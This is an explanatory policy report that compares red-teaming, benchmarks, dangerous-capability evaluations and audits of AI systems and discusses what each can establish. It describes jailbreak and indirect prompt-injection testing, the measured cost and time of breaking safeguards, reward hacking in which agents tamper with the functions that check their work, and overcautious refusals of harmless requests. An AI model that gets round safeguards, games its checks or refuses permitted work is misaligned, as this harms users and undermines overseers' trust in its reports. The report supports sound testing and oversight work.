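# Red-teaming, benchmarking, evaluation and auditing in AI policy: what each can establish and how policy texts confuse them

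## What the four terms mean and where they come from

Red-teaming, benchmarking, evaluation and auditing are ways of testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems and checking on the organisations that build them. Governments ask for all four and companies report having done them, but both often treat the words as interchangeable. They write sentences like "the model was red-teamed and found safe", which also omis who did the testing. Red-teaming is an open-ended adversarial search for ways to make an AI system fail or cause harm. A red team that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown that the chatbot will do so under at least one prompt. If the team finds no failures, it has shown only that those people found none with the time and access they had. Calling the model safe also requires a standard of safety, a measurement against it and someone accountable for the verdict,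 none of which a red team supplies.

One of the early questions people asked the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-rights non-profit in Washington, was what an audit is, even though they already knew they wanted one. The lab's founder, Miranda Bogen (2025), told this story in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* to warn that when lawmakers require a test without saying what it is for, a company can comply by pointing to its red-teaming or its audit and leave the real risk unchanged.

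### Where the words come from

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term "red team" as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

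Military red-teaming covered more than playing the enemy. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, described three kinds of red team: surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates who attack an organisation's own assumptions, and boards that offer independent judgment. An organisation sets up each kind to challenge itself. The US Navy, for instance, has run a programme since the early 1970s that originally looked for weaknesses the Soviet Union could exploit in American missile submarines. The Board also listed ways in which red teams fail, including leaking findings to outsiders, which loses the team the confidence of the people it is supposed to help.

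Computer security adopted red-teaming in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified systems, according to Majumdar and colleagues. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested doing the same to AI. It described a red team as one that deliberately attacks its own organisation's systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. Few people in the AI field knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet held.

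The meaning of red-teaming narrowed as the term moved from the military to AI. A military red team might question whether a plan should exist, whereas an AI red team mostly attacks a finished model with prompts. Majumdar and colleagues regard this as a loss and want red teams involved from the moment someone proposes a product. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for treating AI red-teaming as a branch of computer-security red-teaming, partly so that testers also attack the ordinary software around the model. Usage is still inconsistent, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that writers disagree even on whether to hyphenate the term.

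The term "benchmark" comes from surveying. Surveyors cut a horizontal groove into a surface to support a levelling rod, and measured elevations from that mark (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Computer buyers borrowed the word. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes reports from 1962 that compared machines on prototype tasks, so that a customer did not have to weigh every feature of every vendor's computer. By 1976 such tests were fairly common, and the US government used them in deciding which computers to buy.

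Machine learning got its version of benchmarking in the 1980s through the Common Task Framework, which the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored. The framework combined public training data, enrolled competitors, and a referee who scored the prediction rule each competitor submitted. Speech-recognition and translation researchers who had been updating their results twice a year could now check them every hour. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA wanted to replace grand claims about general intelligence with concrete problems that someone could score.

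Raji and colleagues keep that structure in their definition. A benchmark is one or more datasets plus a metric, which together represent some task or ability, and which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. The definition doesn't include a pass mark. A benchmark ranks models, but a score of 85% doesn't show whether a model is good enough for any particular use.

"Evaluation" is an ordinary word that has never had a single technical meaning. In its broad sense, it covers the other three terms. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review backed by some thirty governments, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's "performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts", and includes benchmarking, red-teaming and audits.

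People who test the most capable models often use "evaluation" much more narrowly, to mean a dangerous-capability evaluation. This measures how far a model can carry out a specified harmful task and usually compares the result with a threshold, a level that obliges the developer to act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda to which more than a hundred scientists, officials and company staff contributed, links evaluations to thresholds by treating evaluations as indicators of risk. A finding that a system could substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks, for example, might count as crossing a red line. Because the word has both a broad and a narrow sense, a developer that reports having "completed its evaluations" may have run a months-long bioweapons study or a short grammar test.

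The term "audit" comes from financial accounting, and before that from the Latin for hearing, because officials once listened while stewards read their accounts aloud. In a modern financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's books against accounting standards and signs an opinion that shareholders and lenders rely on. In this report, an AI audit likewise means that an independent party examines evidence against stated criteria and issues a judgment it is accountable for.

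This makes an audit nearly the opposite of a red-team exercise in one respect. An auditor's opinion is for people outside the organisation, while red teams report to the organisation they attack and work best when its staff talk freely about weak points. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan, who insist in an older security paper that red-teaming "is not an audit" because people who think they are being audited share less about possible vulnerabilities. A regulator who treats red-team findings as grounds for a penalty may therefore receive fewer findings.

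The US government has tried to settle some of this vocabulary. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) with its report on AI accountability. The glossary defines an AI audit as an evaluation "of performance and/or process against transparent criteria". It acknowledges that companies can be said to audit themselves but reserves the word for independent evaluations. This makes the term clearer, but the glossary does not say how independent an auditor must be. Its definition of red-teaming repeats the wording of a 2023 executive order, since rescinded. It has no entry for "benchmark" or "evaluation", even though it defines an audit as an evaluation.

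### What is under test

A sound test can still mislead readers about what was tested, which may be an AI model, an AI system or an organisation. An AI model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is one or more models together with the parts that make a usable product, such as an interface, content filters or web-browsing tools. The organisation is the company or agency behind the model or system, including its staff, procedures and records.

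Results for a model, a system built on it and the organisation responsible for it do not automatically carry over to one another. Testers who reach a model directly may get answers that the product's filter would have stopped, and a model that looks harmless can become part of a risky system once someone connects it to a mailbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that outcomes may depend substantially on configuration. It asks that reports record the system version, the environment, the criteria for success and the elicitation procedure, meaning how testers tried to bring out the most the model can do. An auditor may also find every required document in order at a company whose model behaves badly.

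The table gives the usual case for each practice. The evaluation row uses the narrow sense of the term because the broad sense would repeat the other three rows.

| Practice | Question asked | Object tested | What it produces | Who usually does it | Kind of conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Can someone make it fail or cause harm, and how? | Model or system | Examples of failures and the methods that caused them | The developer's staff, outside experts or recruited crowds | "This failure exists." A search without findings does not show that there are none. |
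| Benchmark | How does it score on these fixed tasks? | Usually a model, sometimes a system | A score | Developers and academic researchers | "A scores higher than B on this test." |
| Evaluation (dangerous-capability) | How far can it get with a specified harmful task when testers push it? | A model, often with tools attached | A level of performance to set against a threshold | Developers, government institutes and specialist testing groups | "It reached at least this level under these conditions." |
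| Audit | Does it meet the stated criteria? | Organisation, system or model | A reported judgment with reasons | A party independent of the one under examination | "It did, or did not, meet these criteria at this time." |

Real exercises often combine these methods. An auditor may use benchmark scores as evidence, and a red team's discoveries may become next year's benchmark questions. Careful writers also define the terms differently. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, classify red-teaming under "qualitative benchmarks" because humans take part in the testing, though this fits poorly with the idea of a benchmark as a fixed set of tasks.

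### Sorting tests by what they are for

Since people disagree about the terms, one option is to classify tests by what they are supposed to achieve. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a CDT report, sorts the aims of testing into four groups. Some tests are meant to inform, by showing what a system is like and what risks it carries. Others are meant to evaluate, which here has yet another sense: judging whether a system, a safeguard or a practice is adequate. Tests can also be used to communicate, by making a system understandable to customers, regulators or the public, and to change behaviour, for instance when a product must pass a test before it can go on sale.

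She then places each test on two scales. One is scope, which runs from broad to narrow in four steps:

- Exploratory work looks for harms without a fixed list, as in open-ended red-teaming or interviews with people a system may affect.
- Structured work goes through a set taxonomy. The DEF CON exercise gave its participants 21 categories, among them "bad math" and surveillance.
- Focused work examines one harm in depth, such as a system's effect on elections, or checks an organisation against a procedural requirement.
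- Specific work applies a defined metric, benchmark or requirement, such as a toxicity score.

The other scale is independence, which has three levels. Low independence means that developers test their own products. They know the system best, but they can also choose the methods most likely to make it look good. Moderate independence means that the examiner is reasonably disinterested but still has ties to the company, as a contractor does. High independence means that the company controls neither what the examiner asks nor whether the findings are published. Journalists and academics often work this way, and a reviewer appointed under a legal settlement can too.

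These degrees overlap with a more familiar set of labels. In first-party testing a company examines itself, in second-party testing it contracts someone else, and in third-party testing the examiner is independent of it. Bogen notes that the line between second and third party is blurry, and two audits of hiring software show how much arrangements with the same label can differ. HireVue hired an auditing company and put the report behind a legal agreement, and readers could not tell how much HireVue had influenced the wording. Its competitor pymetrics paid a university for an audit before the results were in and agreed not to edit the findings. The researchers published the contract, the protocol and the budget. Both companies paid their examiners, but the pymetrics audit gave outsiders far more reason to believe the result, though some scholars still objected to the conflict of interest.

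On this map, benchmarks are at the specific end and mostly serve to inform. Dangerous-capability evaluations are specific or focused, and they evaluate in Bogen's sense once there is a threshold to compare results with. Audits are also near the specific end and need at least moderate independence. They may also serve to bring about change if a law attaches consequences to the outcome. Red-teaming is harder to place because it can have almost any scope.

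Who tests a model and how they test it vary independently. A developer can run a narrow benchmark on its own model or have its staff explore the model for problems. Outsiders have the same choice. The Gender Shades project compared the error rates of facial-analysis products across gender and skin tone, a specific test that led three major providers to reduce the gaps. Activists who document whatever harms they come across are just as independent, but their work is far less specific. Readers therefore can't infer a test's rigour or breadth from the word "external", or who ran it from the word "rigorous".

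Because the scheme sorts by purpose, one term can appear in several places on it. Bogen's main example is red-teaming. An exercise meant to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of people who can explore freely in realistic conditions. Testing whether a particular safeguard works requires specialists, and perhaps a fixed protocol that lets them estimate how often it fails. OpenAI asked GPT-4o's red-teamers both to explore new risks and to stress-test existing protections. Either kind of exercise would satisfy a law that simply requires "red-teaming".

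More independence is not always better, because outsiders can usually examine a product only after its release and often lack the internal access they would need to explain what they see. Company staff can catch a problem before anyone is hurt, but they may not be free to disclose it.

The scheme has gaps, some of which Bogen acknowledges. It doesn't distinguish tests done before release from those done after, or tests of a technical artefact from tests of an organisation's procedures, so two tests can have the same position in the scheme and still answer different questions. A good position also doesn't guarantee a good measurement. New York City's mandatory bias audits of hiring tools, for example, combine an outside auditor with one precise metric, but critics dispute whether that metric reveals much about discrimination.

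## Red-teaming: searching for failures

### How an exercise runs

A red-teaming exercise begins with a threat model, a description of who might use the system to cause harm, how, and who would suffer. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) describes how the company writes one for the outside experts it invites. Staff consider early test results, topics where earlier models broke the content rules, and how they expect people to use the product. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they worried more about misinformation and bias.

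Threat models can be very specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), released with the model to describe its tests and safeguards, lists three catastrophic cyber scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack on critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

Next the organisers choose the attackers. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises on early language models and found three kinds of team: hand-picked specialists, crowds (paid online workers or visitors to a conference), and other language models set up to attack. Crowd workers got about 30 to 50 minutes per task. In two of the six cases, the developer red-teamed the model for six or seven months before release.

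The choice of team affects which failures are found. Crowd workers short of time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone completely untested. Specialists test more thoroughly, but only in the fields the organisers thought to include.

Testers can be given access to different versions of a system: a raw model with no safety measures, a version with some of them, the complete system shortly before launch, or the product that customers already use. Ahmad and colleagues point out that each option has a drawback. Testing a raw model shows what the safeguards will have to contain, but the findings may be obsolete by launch. Testing the released product gives the most realistic results, but too late to protect its first users. For Astra, outside testers used a special connection that showed which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. OpenAI's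 own red team could also read the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) and the internal rules the safeguards enforce.

The organisers also have to decide what counts as a success, ideally before testing starts. Most testers of safeguards look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to help with something it should refuse. But a jailbreak may work for only one question, or confuse the model so badly that its help is useless. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how wide a range of prohibited requests a jailbreak worked on, and then how much of its ability the model kept. In cybersecurity, testers measured the remaining ability with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

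Testers record each prompt and its output, the type of harm, and a severity rating with their reasons for it. The developer then has to work out whether the behaviour breaks any rule. During red-teaming of GPT-4o's speech feature, the model sometimes began imitating the user's voice, which was unwanted and a fraud risk. OpenAI built a safeguard and a test that detects when the voice differs from the approved ones.

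After developers repair a failure, testers repeat the old attacks and try variations on them. Some developers also turn the findings into permanent automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers, had GPT-4 write many more like them, and used an automated grader to check that the system refused or safely reworded each one.

A retest should also check whether the fix caused new problems. Feffer and colleagues mention models so cautious that they would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. The Astra results show a milder form of this overcaution. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it ought to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

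### What a finding proves, and what an empty search proves

One reproducible transcript is enough to prove that a failure exists. A single instance of GPT-4o imitating a user's voice, for example, showed that it could. This is the great strength of red-teaming, and it is why the method works even when the testers are few and unrepresentative. In all six cases that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

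A search that finds nothing proves much less, as the Astra exercise shows. Four private red-teaming firms attacked the model's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which got the model to help develop exploits and which the company then worked to block. The internal team's far better access could explain the difference, and the team may also have counted lesser failures that wouldn't have met the criteria set for the firms. A finding of "no jailbreaks" therefore applies only to the people who searched, with the access, budget and definition of success they had.

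Computing power alone doesn't fix this. For GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. Human testers from the British government still found universal jailbreaks before the same launch.

Anthropic faced the same problem publicly. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after what it described as extensive red-teaming by its own staff and outsiders. SecurityWeek reported that someone claimed soon afterwards to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. On June 12 the US government restricted the model over a cybersecurity jailbreak, and users worldwide did not regain access until July 1, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. When the model returned,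 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale might have shortened the argument over whether a given technique counted as a jailbreak, though it would not have prevented the failure.

People make a different mistake with the numbers that red-teaming produces. Because testers go looking for failures, the share of their attacks that succeed is not the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. The Astra system card has a striking illustration of how far apart two figures for one model can be:

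| Test of severe biological requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Handled safely, on a mix of synthetic, red-team and real user prompts | 94.3% | 99.8% |

OpenAI built the test in the first row from prompts that attacking models had written specifically to break its earlier models, and ran it without the filters that protect the public product. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would give in to nine out of ten dangerous biology requests in ordinary use. The company warns that the older models' scores don't represent real traffic. The second row doesn't measure a failure rate in ordinary use either, because its prompts also lean towards hard cases.

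Astra's 98.2% deserves some caution for the opposite reason. The prompts were aimed at its predecessors, and OpenAI had trained Astra to resist similar attacks. The company took half of the prompts from an attacker that had played no part in the training, which makes the improvement more believable. But the result still doesn't show how Astra would do against prompts tuned to Astra itself.

Counting findings by category has a similar flaw. Anthropic published 38,961 attacks by crowd workers on several of its early models. These workers were the time-pressed testers who kept returning to the easy harms, so the counts partly reflect which harms were quickest to elicit. The most common type of attack is not necessarily the models' worst weakness. Estimating how often a model fails in use requires a sample of that use, which red-teaming does not provide.

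### Discovering harms and measuring safeguards

The two purposes that Bogen separates, discovering unforeseen harms and stress-testing a known safeguard, also lead to different kinds of result.

Discovery can't have a precise success rate, because nobody knows how many harms there are to find. The imitated voice in GPT-4o is a typical discovery. Microsoft's early work on Bing Chat was even more exploratory. Feffer and colleagues observe that some of what its testers called red-teaming was open-ended experimentation to learn what the underlying model could do.

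Measuring a safeguard does produce a number. The testers fix the forbidden requests and the definition of a break, and then record the hours, attempts or money they spend before they get through. They expect to get through eventually. What they learn is the price. (This also separates the exercise from elicitation, where testers would usually rather have no safeguard in the way.)

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, does a lot of red-teaming. In 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before launch. It looked for universal cybersecurity jailbreaks that kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the results from OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found such a jailbreak in every round, in some cases within hours. The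 jailbroken model also seemed to do as well as before on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and blocked them before release, but UK AISI expected further red-teaming to uncover similar ones.

That result gives a rough upper limit on the protection, because a skilled team with good access needed only hours. It gives no lower limit for the finished product, since the company changed the safeguards after each report.

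Earlier UK tests measured the trend. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain malicious requests. Davies (2025), a member of the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The UK government presented the 40-fold figure as a sign of "huge strides" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but conceded that testers had found some way around every system.

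The 40-fold figure covers only two models and a narrow class of requests, so it doesn't show that AI models in general became 40 times safer. Davies reports that his team needed around five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had concentrated on preventing biological misuse and left its other safeguards much as they were. Davies also found that models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

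Models also don't automatically become safer as they get smarter. In the comparison Davies presented, a model's score on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. He attributes the gains in resistance to engineering and investment. If he is right, a company can't cite its new model's intelligence as evidence that the safeguards improved too, and someone has to test them by attacking them.

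The number of hours needed to break a safeguard is an awkward measure, however, because it depends on the attackers' skill and tools. Expert attackers learn from each model they break, and their tools improve. In February 2026 UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took seven hours to break in 2025 might take much less time with such a tool, even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

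FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to get around this by measuring security in dollars and testing every model the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The team combined public jailbreaks with a few of its own to make roughly 1,500 composite attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, at under $300 each in usage fees. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either by its method would cost at least $14,000.

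The comparison between models is the most useful result, because it shows a buyer or regulator which products fall to cheap, recycled attacks, and they can repeat the test next year. The $14,000 figure is less reliable. UK AISI had broken the GPT-5.6 model family in every round before launch. OpenAI had since repaired those specific vulnerabilities, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but it is hard to believe that the best attackers could find no new ones. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that his own test was deliberately not the hardest possible. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next attempt is harder to defend against than a prepared list of attacks.

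Persistent attackers can succeed even when each attack has a small chance of working. In one OpenAI test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material, such as a web page, that an AI agent reads while doing a job. If every attack independently had the same 0.21% chance of working, the chance that the defence survives *n* attacks would be 0.9979 to the power *n*, which falls to one half at about 330 attacks. Real attempts are not independent, so the true number could be quite different, but an attacker who can automate the work may be able to make 330 attempts with little effort.

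For this reason OpenAI also scores some of its tests by worst case. It gives the attacker *n* tries at a harmful request, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help on all of them. If a policy text calls for "the success rate of red-team attacks" without giving the number of tries, a developer could report the rate for a single try or the rate over many, and the difference can be very large.

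### The charge of security theatre

By early 2024, "red-teaming" referred to so many different activities that Feffer and colleagues questioned whether the term could be useful in regulation. They examined the six exercises, 104 research papers on attacking generative AI, and the public comments on red-teaming that the US standards agency NIST had received. They found that practices differed in their purpose, what was tested, the people and resources involved, and what happened to the results.

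Some researchers assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, while others assumed one who could tamper with the training data or run a copy of the model with its safety training removed. About two-thirds of the papers (69) dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private information. They think this balance is wrong, but admit that real risks fall along a spectrum between the two types. They class bomb-making instructions as a disputed harm because some people may find such answers acceptable in certain contexts.

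They were more troubled by what happened afterwards. Developers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the six cases, and none had disclosed the full cost. Every exercise had found problems, but none had led to a decision not to release the model. Companies often did little when outside researchers reported problems, too. In one of the rare cases where a company acted, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to stop an attack that extracted training data, but only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after first reporting the attack.

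On this evidence, Feffer and colleagues argued that using red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater", which reassures people without protecting them. They worried that it could become a rubber stamp. They didn't want to abolish it, and they conceded that the term was useful as a "big-tent idea" covering many kinds of testing. They also acknowledged that companies may do better work than they disclose.

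They proposed a list of questions to ask before, during and after an exercise, including what the threat model is, how much risk is acceptable, whether the testers' resources resemble a real attacker's, who has to make the repairs, and who checks that the repairs work. They suggested that every report should at least state what resources were used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer fixed, and which other tests the developer ran.

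In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues criticised the narrowing of red-teaming to attacks on finished models. They think red-teaming a model is worthwhile, but they want a second, wider kind that follows a system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, and what happens if the product works as planned and still harms people. They also object that most employees who red-team have little background in law, languages or ethics, and that most of the testing is in English.

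This description fits many exercises, though it fits the newest less well. OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers attackers who split a harmful job across several accounts, and its testers attacked the model together with its safeguards. None of the testers was asked to consider whether Astra should exist. But the wider proposal would count planning, design, data, maintenance and most of what companies now call risk management as red-teaming, which would make a statement that a product "was red-teamed" even harder to interpret.

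Majumdar and colleagues agree with the theatre charge unless an organisation tracks each finding, ranks it, fixes what matters and confirms that the fix causes no new problems. Without these steps, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They don't expect a company to fix everything its red team finds.

Developers have mostly replied by pointing to flaws they fixed. Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers found a type of wording that got sexual images past the filters of an early DALL-E system, and that OpenAI strengthened the filters before deploying it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar results from letting American and British government testers attack the company's systems. The testers exposed blind spots in its filters, and one of their automated tools refined a weak attack into a universal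 jailbreak, which the company then used to improve its defences. Developers defend secrecy by arguing that publishing a jailbreak helps attackers. OpenAI keeps a longer internal report on Astra's safeguards for that reason.

The repairs are good evidence against the claim that red-teaming changes nothing. They do less to answer the complaint that outsiders can't judge it, because the companies choose which repairs to describe. The companies also leave out some information that wouldn't help attackers. For example, OpenAI's account of the four firms that tested Astra covers their access and the criteria for success, but not how many hours they worked. When testers find no failures, it is very hard to judge what that shows without knowing how long they searched.

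There is less disagreement on the central point than the word "theatre" suggests. Companies with red-teaming experience were among those asking NIST for clearer guidance, and Ahmad and colleagues cite the Feffer paper in writing that red-teaming alone is "not a panacea". They add that it needs thresholds set by someone outside the company and a way to hold the company accountable for the risks testers discover.

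## Benchmarks: scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks

### How testers produce a score

GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school maths word problems, is a typical benchmark. Testers give the model each problem with instructions for formatting the answer. A program then compares the model's final number with the answer key, and the model's score is the percentage of problems where the two match.

Each step involves a choice that can change the score. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator, and a tester who leaves it out is partly testing arithmetic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring. Exact matching is fast and leaves little room for dispute, but a program that accepts "12" and rejects "twelve" is also testing whether the model follows formatting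 instructions. For longer answers, testers use human graders or, in 17.1% of the benchmarks, another language model, whose mistakes become part of the score.

Models can also answer the same question differently each time. Testers may run every question several times and average the results, or count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, which usually gives a higher score. Two scores are comparable only if the testers made these choices the same way.

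### The margin of error

Even a perfectly run test has a margin of error, because its questions are a sample of all the questions someone could have asked. If a model gets a proportion *p* of *n* randomly chosen questions right, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In about 95% of such tests, the model's true success rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score.

For the model that scored 85% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points. Its true rate is therefore probably between 82.8% and 87.2%. With only 100 questions, the range would be 78% to 92%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

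The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score. If two equally good models each answered a different set of 1,000 questions, their scores could easily differ by 3 points through luck alone. Testers can reduce this uncertainty by giving both models the same questions and comparing the answers one by one, so that neither gets an easier set.

Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, readers often can't tell whether a two-point lead is real. The other 84% can still support conclusions about large differences, such as a score of 90% against one of 40%.

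Running the same question again helps less than adding a new one. Ten runs of 100 questions give a quite precise estimate of how a model does on those questions, but a less precise one of how it would do on similar questions. In its report AI 800-3, NIST addresses this by modelling the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of each model. NIST tried the method on 22 leading models and three common benchmarks, and in many cases it estimated uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques.

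### What a clean result allows

When a safety test records no failures, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the tester has proved the model never fails.

If a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, it passes one random trial with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The failure rate at which it has a 5% chance of passing all *n* trials satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure rate were any higher, the model would pass every trial less than 5% of the time. After no failures in *n* random trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

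The table applies both formulas to tests of three sizes. The last column shows how many failures a product that handles 10 million requests would have if its failure rate were at the upper bound.

| Questions in the test | Margin around a score of 85% | Upper bound on the failure rate after no failures | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 7.0 points | 3% | 300,000 |
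| 1,000 | ± 2.2 points | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | ± 0.7 points | 0.03% | 3,000 |

A perfect score on 1,000 safety questions is consistent with a model that never fails in use and with one that fails 30,000 times in 10 million requests. To get the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. Whether a low rate is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A rate that would only annoy people if the failures were clumsy refusals would be catastrophic if they were usable instructions for a weapon.

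Both formulas also assume that the test questions are a random sample of the inputs that matter. If every question was in English, the bound doesn't cover requests in Yoruba. A version of this problem affects tests for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task by exploiting a loophole, for instance by tampering with the function that checks the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents built on 13 leading models and found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Simple changes to the test environment also cut cheating by 87.7% without making the agents worse at the tasks. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and is likely to differ if the model is deployed in a harder or less carefully designed one.

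The rule of three doesn't apply to a red-team search that finds nothing, either. The four firms that found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra were looking for weak points, and attackers learn from one attempt to the next. Their attempts were therefore not a random sample, so there is no *n* to put into the formula.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

A benchmark called "reasoning" may mostly test memory. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly.

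Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how to check a benchmark's validity. They consider it generally valid for primary-school maths, but its creators offered it as a way to study "informal reasoning" and said that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logic. A wrong answer could therefore come from misreading the story, bad logic or bad arithmetic, and the score doesn't separate them. The score supports claims about mathematical reasoning less well than claims about word problems, and claims about reasoning in general less well still.

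A benchmark can also miss a weakness because of how its questions were chosen. AIME, an American maths competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from AIME questions would not predict how a model does with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

The review started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword searches cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 experts then read the rest and kept 445. Each of the 445 introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors concluded.

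Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Definitions were often contested in benchmarks of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want), because people disagree about what counts as "harmless". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. All the questions came from easily available datasets in 12.3% of benchmarks, and some did in another 27.0%. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

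The review left out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, including some that appear in launch announcements. Most papers had one main reviewer, and when two experts coded the same paper they agreed only moderately. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding that even a peer-reviewed benchmark may not measure what its title claims.

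*Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general abilities. Many of the safety scores rose with general knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used in training. A company could therefore make a model more capable and report its higher safety score as progress on safety, without having done any safety work. The paper proposed that safety researchers concentrate on goals they can empirically separate from general improvement.

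If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with scores on a general test, the benchmark adds little to what the general test already shows, and a rising score is poor evidence of work aimed specifically at what the benchmark measures. The benchmark may still be useful, since a model that knows more medicine may give safer medical advice.

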